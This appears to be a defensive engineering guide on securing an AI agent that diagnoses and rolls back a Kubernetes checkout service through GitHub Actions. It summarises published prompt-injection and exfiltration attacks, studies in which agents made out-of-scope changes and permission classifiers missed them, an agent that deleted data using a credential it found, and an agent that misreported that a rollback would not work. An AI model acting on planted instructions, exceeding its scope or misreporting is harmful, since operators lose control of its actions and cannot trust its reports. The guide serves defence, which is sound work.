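2. When the agent later requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same input always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one customer caused ten errors.

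All of the researchers' attacks failed against this defence. An attack could still get through in a log entry that matches no template. The checkout agent is particularly exposed because it runs just after a new version has failed, and that version may write new kinds of error messages. The retailer should rebuild the templates when it tests each release and withhold any log line that matches none of them.

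Withholding lines makes diagnosis harder, and so does masking if an unusual customer name crashes checkout. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents rarely need customers' text to find a fault. When an agent does need it, it can report the label and leave an engineer to look up the original text.

### Separating diagnosis from repair

So far, a helper program in the agent's own job has requested the token for the tool servers. It is safer to move this step to a separate job that runs no model. This excerpt from the workflow leaves out the release job and the individual steps:

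```yaml
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
jobs:
  diagnose-checkout:
    needs: release
    if: ${{ !cancelled() && needs.release.result == 'failure' }}
    environment: checkout-diagnosis
    permissions:
      contents: read
      actions: read
      id-token: write
    outputs:
      repair: ${{ steps.choice.outputs.repair }}
  repair-checkout:
    needs: diagnose-checkout
    if: >-
      ${{ !cancelled() &&
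      needs.diagnose-checkout.result == 'success' &&
      contains(fromJSON('["restart", "rollback"]'),
      needs.diagnose-checkout.outputs.repair) }}
    environment: checkout-repair
    permissions:
      id-token: write
```

The workflow starts only when someone pushes or merges code into `main`, so an outsider can't start it with an issue or a comment. GitHub normally skips jobs that depend on a failed one, but `!cancelled()` overrides this.

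The tool servers should now accept only tokens from the `checkout-repair` environment. The diagnosis job runs in a different environment, so it can't obtain these tokens even if an attacker fully controls the agent. The release job keeps its more powerful credential in a third environment.

A short script reads the agent's answer and outputs "restart", "rollback" or nothing to the repair job, which ignores anything else. Without this restriction, splitting the jobs would have protected the retailer very little. In 419 of the 496 exploitable workflows that Wang and colleagues found, the attacker's influence passed through the model's answer into a later script.

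An attacker who misleads the agent can still cause a needless restart or rollback. The attacker could also make the agent's report name the wrong service as the cause or recommend a harmful command, so an engineer should check any command in the report before running it. The pipeline should display the report as plain text, because a chat program that loaded an image from a link in the report would send any data hidden in the link to the attacker's server.

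Podala Narasimha recommends splitting the agent itself into a "reader", which sees the logs but can't act, and a "planner", which chooses actions from the reader's summary. The planner never sees the original text, so an instruction in a log line can't redirect it directly. But the false explanations in Pasquini and colleagues' attack could still fool the reader, which would then pass the wrong diagnosis to the planner in its summary. For checkout, a second agent would add little, because the repair job accepts only two words.

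Wang and colleagues also suggest giving an agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the text out of the workflow author's prompt, but the model still reads it. Daelman reports that attacks on Claude Code succeeded even when the agent fetched the text itself.

### Keeping secrets away from the agent

The diagnosis job needs a token for the cluster and a key for the model provider, but the agent doesn't have to hold either. The helper outside the agent's container can forward the agent's requests and add the right credential to each one. An earlier step can download the code and the failed job's log, so the agent doesn't need a GitHub token.

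The published attacks suggest several rules for the container:

- **Run every tool inside it.** Claude Code Action leaked a key because its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox.
- **Hide the machine's other processes.** Copilot's shell could read credentials from them.
- **Share only the files the agent needs.** These are a copy of the code and the failed job's log. Login files and kubeconfigs stay outside.
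- **Block access to the pipeline's cache.** Wang and colleagues cite an attack known as Clinejection, which began with an issue, altered files in the cache and ended with the unauthorized publication of a package. At the retailer, the next release could install a program from an altered cache.
- **Turn off detailed output.** It can copy every file the agent reads into the job log. In a public repository, outsiders can read that log.

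Microsoft and Wiz both got around models' refusals to reveal keys. Podala Narasimha's rule of keeping secrets out of the model's context is more dependable, because nobody can then trick the model into leaking them.

The logs may still contain passwords or customers' data. Before it passes a log on, the helper can apply the masking templates and remove recognizable tokens, keys and addresses. Neither step will catch everything, so the agent's outbound connections also need limits.

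### Limiting the network

A job on GitHub's machines can normally connect to most of the internet. The agent's container should be able to reach only the helper over the network, and the helper connects to the cluster's API server and the model provider.

An agent can leak data even if it can only connect to trusted addresses. Copilot's firewall, for example, allowed connections to GitHub, where the agent could publish data. The checkout agent doesn't need to contact GitHub, because the job has already downloaded the files.

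The connection to the model provider remains open, and everything in the agent's context goes there. If the agent could contact the provider directly, an attacker could plant text containing their key and instructions to upload logs to their account. The helper prevents this by replacing any key in a request with the retailer's own.

Podala Narasimha's network policy for agents that run inside a cluster blocks all outgoing traffic except DNS lookups and traffic to the gateway and the model provider's address. Standard Kubernetes network policies filter by IP address, which doesn't work well when the provider's addresses change. Google's managed Kubernetes service can filter by hostname instead, and Microsoft's offers this as a paid option. Operators using Amazon's service have to install software such as Cilium or send the traffic through a proxy.

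The sample policy lets the agent look up any hostname. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data through the lookups alone, if the agent puts the data into the hostnames. The policy should allow lookups only for the gateway and the model provider. The container in the retailer's pipeline doesn't need to look up any hostnames itself, because the helper does it.

### The Rule of Two and its cost

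The company Meta has proposed a simple test for such designs, the "Agents Rule of Two". An agent should have at most two of these in one session:

- untrusted input, such as issues or logs
- access to sensitive systems or data
- the ability to change something or communicate externally

Planted text can make an agent steal data or do damage if the agent reads text from outsiders, holds credentials and can make changes. Google's issue-sorting agent met all three conditions, since it read strangers' issues, held credentials and could edit a public page. Microsoft recommends never combining the three, while Podala Narasimha allows the combination if a person approves the action.

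Following the rule strictly would make the checkout agent much less useful, whichever property the retailer removed:

| Property removed | What the agent would do | What the retailer would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Read pod states and image names, but no logs | It could spot a mistyped image version, but probably not a failed database login |
| Sensitive access | Investigate a test copy with invented data | It would miss faults that occur only in production |
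| State change and outside communication | Write a report for the retailer's engineers | Checkout would stay down until someone read it |

Even an agent that only writes reports communicates externally if an outside company runs its model. The retailer can accept that connection if the provider is trustworthy and the helper controls the key.

Splitting the pipeline into two jobs is a compromise. The diagnosis job reads untrusted text and sensitive logs but can't change the cluster. It passes only one word to the repair job, which can. The pipeline as a whole still has all three properties, and an outsider may be able to trigger a restart or rollback. That risk is reasonable if an hour without orders would cost the retailer more than an unnecessary rollback. Otherwise, the repair job should wait for an engineer's approval.

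An agent can also cause harm while following the rule. Microsoft describes an attack on a copy of an open-source documentation project, where an AI bot could search and read the files and open pull requests. An outsider's issue led the bot to propose a page with hidden code that would have stolen visitors' login sessions if someone had merged the pull request. The bot apparently didn't need any secrets for this, only untrusted input and the ability to propose a change.

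## Checks and limits that replace review of each call

Nobody watches the checkout agent's commands as it runs them. Asking an engineer to approve each one would help less than it seems, because people approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests to run a command. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

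Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked on someone else's test project, so they had less to lose than an engineer on a production cluster. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. Neither point explains why refusals became less common as the session went on.

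People review plans more carefully than individual commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Some users probably reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. Still, engineers' attention is better spent on a few important decisions than on every command.

### What automatic approval catches

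Claude Code's auto mode replaces the person with a second model, called a classifier. It works like this:

1. Reads and most edits to files in the project go ahead without review.
2. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't argue for a command, and text planted in a log doesn't reach the classifier directly.
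3. A quick first check answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower check reasons about it and decides.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way.

Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force push, which overwrites a branch's history.

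The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. It did far worse in an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used operations tasks with deliberately vague targets. In that test, auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the task. Over a third of all the changes never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing files in the project. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked.

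These results are compatible because the tests contained different kinds of mistake. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous in any context, but restarting the payments service looks routine even if the task was to repair checkout. The retailer's agent is more likely to make the second kind of mistake, which automatic approval is worse at catching.

A later test used the same 128 tasks with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that the products' permission checkers approved 54–93% of out-of-scope actions. None of the checkers blocked such actions significantly more often than legitimate ones. Replacing the checker with a stronger model didn't solve the problem. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused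 to give a verdict and the product treats a refusal as a block.

The checkers often lacked the information they needed to judge an action correctly, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool's output. The researchers then added a statement of the permitted environment, owner and component to each request and reran the checkers on the same actions.

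| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. With the original requests, 91 of 384 runs ended with an out-of-scope change. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none of them proposed one. Yang and colleagues wrote the statements from the benchmark's answer key, so every statement was complete. Agents may not do as well when an operator leaves out a rule.

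The checker still missed some cases because the command contained only an identifier, such as a job number, and the checker couldn't tell whose job it was. In a separate comparison across several models, checkers that knew the rules missed 60% of wrongful job cancellations, but 4% when they also received the earlier tool outputs.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Auto mode behaves differently when nobody is present. According to the original post, Claude Code ends an unattended run after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, states that the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so an operator who relies on the older description has no stop rule.

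For pipelines, the documentation suggests a mode called `dontAsk`, which refuses any action that would normally require a person's approval unless the operator has allowed it in advance. This suits the retailer's diagnosis job, which needs only a short list of commands for reading pods and logs. Firm prohibitions also belong in the operator's rules. The classifier will enforce an instruction given in the conversation, such as "don't push", but it can lose that instruction when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

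### Before a change: the exact target and a dry run

The checkout agent's prompt should name the cluster, the `shop` namespace and the `checkout` Deployment, and state that everything else is out of scope. If the agent suspects another service, it should say so in its report. The tool servers should read the cluster and the Deployment from their own configuration, so the repair job never supplies either. If an agent uses kubectl directly, its operator should require `--context` and `--namespace` on every command.

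A reviewer who sees the exact command may still not know what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make migrate`, which should update a database but, in one of the paper's test projects, also deletes three tables. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a container, records the effects and passes them to a model for approval. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. In this case, the recorded effects showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command.

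Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. On tasks where the harm was hidden in a program that the command started, the share fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Observing the effects mattered because predictions were too vague. The approver blocked 61.8% of harmless commands when a model predicted their effects, but only 1.0% when it had a record of what happened.

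Caper switches off the network because it can't undo anything outside its container. A kubectl command needs the network to reach its cluster, so it would fail inside Caper. Kubernetes has its own preview, the dry run. Its design document, *KEP-576* (2018), describes a request that goes through admission, validation and the check for conflicting edits without taking effect. The reply should be as close as possible to that of a real write. If the request would call an admission webhook that doesn't support dry runs, the API server rejects it.

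A dry run needs the same permission as the real write. The Kubernetes documentation lists the attributes the API server uses to check permissions, such as the user, the verb and the object, and the dry-run flag isn't one of them. An agent given `patch` permission "only for dry runs" can therefore make real changes by leaving out the flag. An admission policy can distinguish a dry run from a real write because the request it examines has a `dryRun` field. An administrator could create an account for previews and use a policy to reject its real writes, but the account could make real changes if someone removed the policy.

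The retailer doesn't need such an account. The rollback tool server already has `patch` permission, so it can do the dry run itself:

1. It reads the live Deployment and checks that the image is still the one from the failed release. If an engineer has already repaired checkout, it stops.
2. It sends the rollback as a dry run.
3. It compares the reply with the live object. Apart from Kubernetes' own bookkeeping fields, only the pod template's specification should differ. A change to the number of copies, for example, means that something is wrong.
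4. It sends the real patch.

Someone could still change checkout between the last two steps. A JSON Patch, one of the formats that the API server accepts, can guard against this with a `test` operation:

```
[
  {"op": "test",
   "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/image",
   "value": "registry/checkout:5.3"},
  {"op": "replace",
   "path": "/spec/template/spec",
   "value": <specification from the saved template>}
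]
```

If checkout no longer runs version 5.3, the API server rejects the whole patch, so the tool server can't roll back a newer release that someone has just installed.

A successful dry run shows only that the API server would accept the change. No controller acts on the change and no pod starts, so the dry run won't reveal that an image is missing or that the older version can't read the database.

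### During a repair: approvals, limits and stop rules

Most of the checkout agent's repairs can run without approval. The exceptions are a rollback of a release that changed the database or fixed a security flaw, and any second change after a repair has failed. These approval requests should be rare enough for an engineer to read each one properly.

Each approval should cover exact arguments and expire, as in Podala Narasimha's gateway. To enforce the exact arguments, the tool server can store with each approval a fingerprint of the cluster, the Deployment, the current image and the proposed patch. If any of these differs when the call arrives, the fingerprint won't match and the tool server refuses the call. Claude Code's auto mode applies approvals almost as narrowly. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" is not enough to approve a force-push, because the user must also name the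 branch, and an approval normally covers one action.

GitHub can hold the repair job for up to 30 days until a chosen reviewer approves it. After even a few hours, a rollback might remove a good release, so the tool server should reject any repair whose diagnosis is more than, say, 15 minutes old, even if someone has approved it.

Another safeguard is to limit how often anything can change. Podala Narasimha lists rate limits, budgets and circuit breakers (automatic stops) under "bounded autonomy", but doesn't suggest numbers. For checkout, the normal failure rate can help set them. The retailer expects about two failed releases a week, so limits of one automatic change per failed release and one per hour would rarely block a needed change. The two tool servers need to share the count, or the pipeline could restart checkout and then roll it back within the same hour.

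A separate limit should cover the whole cluster. If agents for several services ask for repairs within ten minutes, the services probably have a common problem, such as a failed database or network. The tool servers should then refuse further changes and alert an engineer. The count of repair requests has to survive a restart of the tool servers and be stored where the agents can't edit it.

An agent can also get stuck without changing anything. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes*, an account by engineers who run a diagnostic agent, describes a limit on how many rounds the agent can spend forming and testing theories. The limit is eight rounds for a simple investigation and 15 for a complex one, or twice the number that nearly all successful investigations need, whichever is lower. When the agent reaches the limit, it hands its evidence to a person. Each investigation also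 has a time limit of 15 minutes.

The retailer can set the same time limit with `timeout-minutes: 15` on the diagnosis job, replacing GitHub's default of six hours. If a repair fails, the agent should not make a second attempt. In SREGym, agents with a wrong diagnosis made more repair attempts than those with a correct one, so a failed repair is a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

### After a change: a test under load

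The tool server should first wait for the rollout to finish. It reads the Deployment until the status shows that all of checkout's pods are up to date and available. Before relying on that status, it has to check that `observedGeneration` has caught up with `generation`, because until then the status may describe the Deployment as it was before the change.

Available pods can still fail under traffic, for example if their pool of database connections is too small. A script should therefore measure failed and slow orders for a fixed period, such as ten minutes. Customers may place too few orders in that time to reveal a problem. If checkout handles two orders a minute at night, it will receive about 20, and even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

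The script can send test orders to fill the gap. One order every two seconds gives 300 results in ten minutes, and if all of them succeed, the failure rate is probably below 1%. The orders should go through the same database as real ones but use a test payment account, and the warehouse must ignore them. The script should send them slowly at first, because a service that has just recovered may not handle a sudden burst.

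If checkout passes, the tool servers should reject further changes until the next failed release. In Incident-Arena, agents that kept making changes after a full repair passed less often than those that stopped. If checkout fails, the script alerts an engineer and leaves the service as it is.

HelixML plans a different response for its storage agent, which would check after a merge that the volume has grown and the alert has cleared, and open another pull request if something had gone wrong. This is reasonable while a person merges every request, but once merging is automatic, a wrong diagnosis could enlarge the same volume several times. Follow-up requests should therefore count towards the same limit as the original.

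### Retries, overlapping jobs and reruns

Pipelines routinely repeat, overlap and interrupt jobs, which does little harm to a test suite but can do real damage to a repair.

If the restart tool server restarts checkout but its reply gets lost, the repair job treats the call as failed and retries it, so checkout restarts twice. Repeating a rollback can be worse, because `kubectl rollout undo` returns to the previous version and running it twice brings the faulty release back.

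The remedy is to make a second identical request harmless. A rollback that specifies its target is safe to repeat, and the `test` operation in the JSON Patch makes the repeat fail because the image has already changed. For restarts, the tool server can write the pipeline run's ID into the `restartedAt` annotation instead of the current time. Repeating the patch then leaves the template unchanged, so Kubernetes doesn't replace any pods.

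The tool server should also record each run's change before making it, and record the result afterwards. *Kubernetes Gave AI Agents a Place to Run* (Fussell, 2026) points out that Kubernetes can restart a crashed agent but doesn't track which steps the agent had completed. A restarted agent might therefore pay the same refund twice. If the tool server finds a recorded change with no result, it should check the live Deployment first.

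Agents that run as Kubernetes Jobs, which run a task to completion, also need automatic retries turned off, because Kubernetes retries a failed Job up to six times by default. The example in InfoQ does this with `backoffLimit: 0` and `restartPolicy: Never`. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the same program may occasionally start twice even with these settings, which is another reason to keep the record.

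Two jobs can also work on checkout at once. A developer might merge a fix while the agent is still diagnosing the previous release, and the agent might then roll back the fix. GitHub can make the runs take turns if these lines are at the top of the workflow:

```yaml
concurrency:
  group: checkout-production
  cancel-in-progress: false
```

The next release then waits until the diagnosis and any repair have finished. By default, GitHub keeps only one run waiting in each group and cancels it when a newer one arrives. That is acceptable because the newer release normally includes the older change. The setting doesn't affect an engineer using kubectl or another repository's pipeline. The two tool servers can avoid acting at the same time by sharing a Lease, a small Kubernetes object that programs use as a lock. The `test` operation protects against rollbacks that collide with anyone else's new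 release.

A developer with an urgent fix may cancel the run rather than wait. GitHub interrupts the current step and kills it about ten seconds later. If the API server has already stored the patch, Kubernetes keeps replacing pods, but the pipeline no longer checks whether checkout works. So the tool server, rather than the job, should start the load test and report the result. Each repair should also be a single patch, so that nobody can interrupt it between two steps.

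Tokens can also expire partway through a repair job. GitHub's identity tokens last only minutes, which is too short for a rollout followed by a ten-minute test. If the job requests the result with an expired token, it gets a 401 error, even though the repair may have succeeded. The job should get a new token for each call, including the first call after a wait for approval. It should treat a 401 as an unknown result and request the result again instead of repeating the repair. The tool server's own token also changes, so the server has to reread the token file. The official Go client library for Kubernetes does this automatically.

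When someone reruns failed jobs in GitHub, a script repeats its commands, but an agent starts a new investigation. InfoQ notes that two investigations of the same problem can take completely different paths. For example, the first might restart the checkout service and the second might roll it back. Making the model's output less random wouldn't prevent this, because the logs and pods have changed between runs.

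GitHub's identity token contains a run ID, which stays the same when someone reruns the jobs, and an attempt number, which increases. If the tool servers allow one change per run ID, a rerun can produce a new diagnosis but not a second change. The engineer who started the rerun is available to approve another repair. The pipeline should keep the first diagnosis next to the new one, because a disagreement between them is a sign that neither is reliable.

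### Widening access in stages

With these limits in place, an operator still has to decide when the agent may act without approval. InfoQ describes four stages, each with its own service account and permissions:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Diagnose real incidents, with its results reviewed afterwards | 100 incidents, over 95% diagnosed correctly, no unsafe attempts |
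| Assist | Give its diagnosis to the engineer on call | 150 incidents, over 90% agreement, no recommendations outside its scope |
| Limited repair | Make low-risk changes after approval | 100 repairs, over 99% successful, under 1% rolled back |
| Autonomous | Resolve routine incidents alone | None; this is the last stage |

The engineers also wrote rules that move the agent back a stage if it diagnoses fewer than 92% of incidents correctly over 30 days, if more than 2% of its repairs need rolling back, or if it acts outside its permitted scope. Each promotion is a reviewed change to configuration files, not to the agent's code. The sample settings for limited repair need tightening, though, because they allow the agent to delete pods and events, and events are part of the evidence about a fault.

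The numbers of runs in such plans are usually too small for the confidence that operators place in them. If an agent fails in a proportion *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that *n* clean runs leave open, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

HelixML wants to see 50 correct volume changes before it allows automatic merging. For 50 changes, the formula gives 5.8%, or about one wrong change in 17.

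| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 5,990 | 0.05% |

These figures apply only if no run fails. To show a failure rate below 1%, the operator needs 473 runs if one fails and 628 if two fail.

The last test in InfoQ has the same weakness. With 100 repairs, "over 99% successful" means all 100 must succeed, and even then the true failure rate could be 3.0%. The test would also hold back nearly two thirds of agents whose true failure rate is only 1%, because such an agent has a 37% chance of getting 100 repairs right in a row. A test with more repairs that allows a few failures would be fairer and more informative.

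At two failed releases a week, the retailer would need almost three years to collect 299 real repairs. Tests on a deliberately broken copy of checkout are faster. InfoQ estimates model fees of 15 to 40 cents for a simple investigation, which comes to about $45 to $120 for 299 runs. The faults have to vary and resemble those that occur in production. Repeating a test with the same mistyped image version 299 times would show only that the agent can handle that one mistake.

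Each kind of change needs its own count, because fifty correct volume changes are no evidence about rollbacks. The required number depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A possible failure rate of 5.8% may be acceptable for restarts, because an unnecessary restart usually does little harm. It is less acceptable for enlarging volumes, HelixML's own case, because each mistake is permanent.

The count of test runs restarts when the model, prompt or agent program changes, because the earlier runs tested a different agent. The change to Claude Code's stop rule shows why this includes new versions of the program. The retailer should pin the versions of all three and turn off automatic updates. It should also keep its test faults so that it can rerun all 299 before an upgrade. Until the new combination passes, the repair job should wait for an engineer's approval.

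## Logging, stopping the agent and restoring the cluster

Even with narrow permissions and rate limits, the checkout agent will probably make a wrong change at some point. An engineer then has to find out what it did, stop it and repair the damage. This takes preparation, because nobody can add a missing log entry or backup afterwards.

### Tracing a change to its cause

Suppose an engineer comes in on Monday and finds checkout running last week's version. The cluster shows that something rolled it back, but not why. To reconstruct the decision, the engineer needs records from several systems:

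| Record | What it should contain | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The failed release, its commit and whoever merged it | GitHub |
| Versions | The model, the prompt and the agent program | The pipeline, before the agent starts |
| Tool calls | Each request the agent made and the result it received | The helper outside the agent's container |
| Approval, if any | The approver, the time and the exact arguments | The tool server |
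| Repair | The Deployment before and after the change, or the reason for a refusal | The tool server |
| Audit entry | The request that reached the API server, and its answer | The API server |

All six need the same identifier. GitHub's run ID works well if the retailer adds the attempt number.

The diagnosis job's identity token already contains both numbers. Kubernetes' *KEP-3331* lets an administrator map a token's claims to extra fields on the user, and Microsoft offers the same mapping on its managed service. The API server then writes those fields into the audit entry for every request the job makes.

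Tool servers send repairs to the API server under their own accounts, so the log entries for repairs lack these fields. A restart already includes the run ID in its `restartedAt` annotation, and the rollback server can add a similar annotation to its patch. Both servers can also save the audit ID, a unique value that the API server assigns to each request and returns with its reply.

DevToCash's *Audit Trails for DevOps AI Agents* (2026) recommends a simpler method: putting the run ID in the User-Agent header, which a program uses to identify itself. It also recommends putting the ID in the agent's AWS sessions and commit messages. However, Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* warns that the header comes from the client and "must not be trusted". An agent with a shell could send another run's ID in the header, though it can't alter the ID in the identity token, because GitHub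 signs the token.

Podala Narasimha recommends joining all these steps in one trace, a timeline of linked events. Kubo's *Your AI Agent Is Running on K3s, But You Have No Idea* (2026) suggests OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces that has conventions for AI agents. But the agent's own program often sends the trace, and the security vendor ARMO points out that a compromised agent can stop or falsify it. Another vendor, hoop.dev, advises storing the record where the agent has no write access and including refused requests in it. At the retailer, the helper already forwards everything the agent sends to the cluster and the model provider, so it can keep this log. The log may contain customers' data, so the retailer should restrict access to it and delete old entries.

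### What the API server's audit log leaves out

Kubernetes' *Auditing* defines four levels of detail:

| Level | What an entry contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Everything |
| Metadata | User, time, verb, object and response code | What a change altered and what a read returned |
| Request | The same, plus the body of the request | The resulting object and what a read returned |
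| RequestResponse | The same, plus the body of the reply | The object's state before the change |

An API server without an audit policy file records no audit events. The policy is a list of rules, and the first rule that matches a request determines how much detail is logged. On a managed service, the provider usually writes the policy, but the customer may have to turn the log on.

At the Metadata level, the log would show that the rollback server patched checkout at 3:12 a.m., but not which image it installed. At the Request level, it would also include the patch as the client sent it. If an admission webhook then changed the object, the entry would record that change in an annotation.

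Logging everything at the highest level is dangerous because the API server would copy into the log the contents of every Secret a program reads and every service account token the server issues. Anyone who can read the log can then use those credentials. For this reason, the sample policy in the Kubernetes documentation logs Secrets only at the Metadata level.

That sample doesn't suit checkout, though. It records request bodies for the core API group and for `extensions`, the group that Deployments used to belong to. They are now in `apps`, so the sample's final rule logs them only at Metadata. This policy records changes to Deployments in shop and keeps everything else, including Secrets, at Metadata:

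```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
rules:
- level: Request
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete"]
  namespaces: ["shop"]
  resources:
  - group: "apps"
    resources: ["deployments", "deployments/scale"]
- level: Metadata
```

It can still expose a password, because a rollback's patch contains the whole pod template and anything a developer wrote into it.

Audit log entries can also go missing. When the API server sends them to an outside service, it buffers up to 10,000 by default and drops any beyond that. When it writes them to a local file, it normally waits for each write to finish, but the file may be lost with the cluster. The retailer should copy the file to storage outside the cluster and monitor `apiserver_audit_error_total`, which counts entries lost to export errors.

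The log can also help with detection. Podala Narasimha suggests alerts for verbs, namespaces or request rates that are unusual for an agent. For a more exact check, the retailer can compare the log with the tool servers' own records. If a patch under a tool server's account has no matching record, someone else may have the server's token.

### A change that Kubo could not trace

Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) describes an investigation that failed for lack of such records. The company had just started running an AI agent on K3s, a lightweight version of Kubernetes, and saw signs that the agent had done something to the cluster's resources. The team wanted to know whether it had changed the configuration by mistake, but they learned from the audit log only which service account had called the API and when.

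Kubo found two causes. The audit policy didn't record the content of requests, and several agent tasks shared a service account or token, so they all appeared under one name in the audit log.

A higher audit level would have shown which field changed, if any. The team also wanted to know what the agent was trying to do, and for that they needed a record of its tool calls.

Separate accounts would have fixed the shared name. When agents share an account, Kubernetes' *KEP-4193*, a stable feature since version 1.32, can help by giving each service account token its own ID. The ID appears in the audit entries for the token's creation and for every request made with it, so an investigator can find out who requested the token. But the ID can't distinguish between two tasks that use the same token.

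### Commands that leave no exec entry

When someone runs `kubectl exec`, the API server logs a request to `pods/exec`. An agent with the `nodes/proxy` permission can avoid this log entry by sending the command directly to a node's kubelet. Limanowski and Brown (2026) report in *When “Read-Only” Isn’t* that the audit log then contains only access reviews, which are requests the kubelet sends to the API server to check whether the caller has permission.

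At the Metadata level, the audit log entry for an access review contains the kubelet's name but not the caller's, because the caller's name is in the request body, which that level omits. An operator who can't remove `nodes/proxy` from every role should log `subjectaccessreviews` at the Request level, though the log still won't include the command the caller ran. Limanowski and Brown also recommend blocking network access to the kubelet's port, 10250, for everything except the API server and approved monitoring programs.

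### The agent's own explanation

An agent's explanation of what happened can be wrong, even though it takes only seconds to get. The Replit agent, for example, wrongly claimed that a rollback wouldn't work. If planted text misled an agent during the task, the same text may affect its explanation. Podala Narasimha lists misleading summaries among the risks that technical controls can't remove.

The agent's explanation still helps an engineer decide what to check in the logs. If the agent reports that it rolled back checkout because of a database error, the engineer can look for that error in the helper's log and for the patch in the audit log. If either is missing, the explanation is wrong or that log is incomplete.

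### Stopping the agent

The retailer can stop the checkout agent in four steps:

1. Cancel the running job and any run that is waiting behind it. Otherwise GitHub starts the waiting release as soon as the first run ends, and if that release fails too, it starts another agent.
2. Block new agent jobs. Disabling the whole workflow would also stop releases, including the one that might fix checkout. It is better to have both agent jobs check a repository variable, such as `AGENT_ENABLED`, that an engineer can switch off.
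3. Delete the role bindings of all three identities: the diagnosis job and the two tool servers.
4. Deal with the tokens that the agent or the tool servers already hold.

Cancelling a workflow doesn't always stop its jobs at once. According to the *Workflow cancellation reference*, GitHub rechecks each running job's condition and lets the job continue if the condition is still true, as it is with `always()`. The retailer's jobs use `!cancelled()`, so they stop. For jobs that don't respond, GitHub (2023) introduced a force-cancel request that ignores such conditions. On a company's own build machines, a process can also detach from the job and keep running, as the test repository *github actions signal handling demo* shows.

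Deleting the role bindings also stops anyone who has copied a token, because the API server checks permissions on every new request. On a GitOps cluster, the engineer has to remove the bindings from Git as well, or the controller may put them back. If the agent uses a cloud role, the engineer has to remove that role's permissions too.

Podala Narasimha recommends combining these measures in a single rehearsed "kill switch" that also cuts the agent's network access and ends its gateway sessions. A script is a good idea because few people follow a checklist well in the middle of the night. The script needs permission to delete role bindings, so the agent must not be able to edit or run it. Revoking the agent's identity is enough even if its pod keeps running, as Podala Narasimha argues, but only if the agent has no other credential. PocketOS's agent had found another credential.

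Stopping an agent mostly prevents further damage, because a deletion like the one at PocketOS is over before anyone can respond to an alert.

### How long tokens last and how to revoke them

Deleting a role binding leaves the token valid. If an engineer later restores the binding, anyone with a stolen copy of the token regains the agent's permissions. The engineer therefore has to invalidate the old tokens before restoring the binding.

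How to revoke an agent's access depends on the kind of token it uses. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains that Kubernetes keeps no central record of short-lived tokens, so nobody can revoke one individually. Deleting the pod a token belongs to invalidates that token. Deleting and re-creating the service account invalidates all of its tokens, because the new account has a different internal ID. But role bindings refer to an account by name, so if they still exist, the new account immediately gets the old permissions. The bindings should therefore be deleted first.

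Client certificates are the hardest credentials to invalidate. Kubernetes' *Hardening Guide* states that the only way to invalidate one before it expires is to replace the keys of the authority that signed it, which can disrupt the cluster. Datadog Security Labs notes that the first user of a cluster on Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service gets a certificate that lasts two years. An agent that has copied an engineer's kubeconfig may hold such a certificate.

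| Credential | Normal lifetime | How to end it early |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub identity token | Minutes | Remove its permissions and let it expire |
| Temporary AWS credentials | One hour by default | Block the role's existing sessions in AWS |
| Token that Kubernetes mounts in a pod | Replaced about every hour, but may work for up to a year | Delete the pod |
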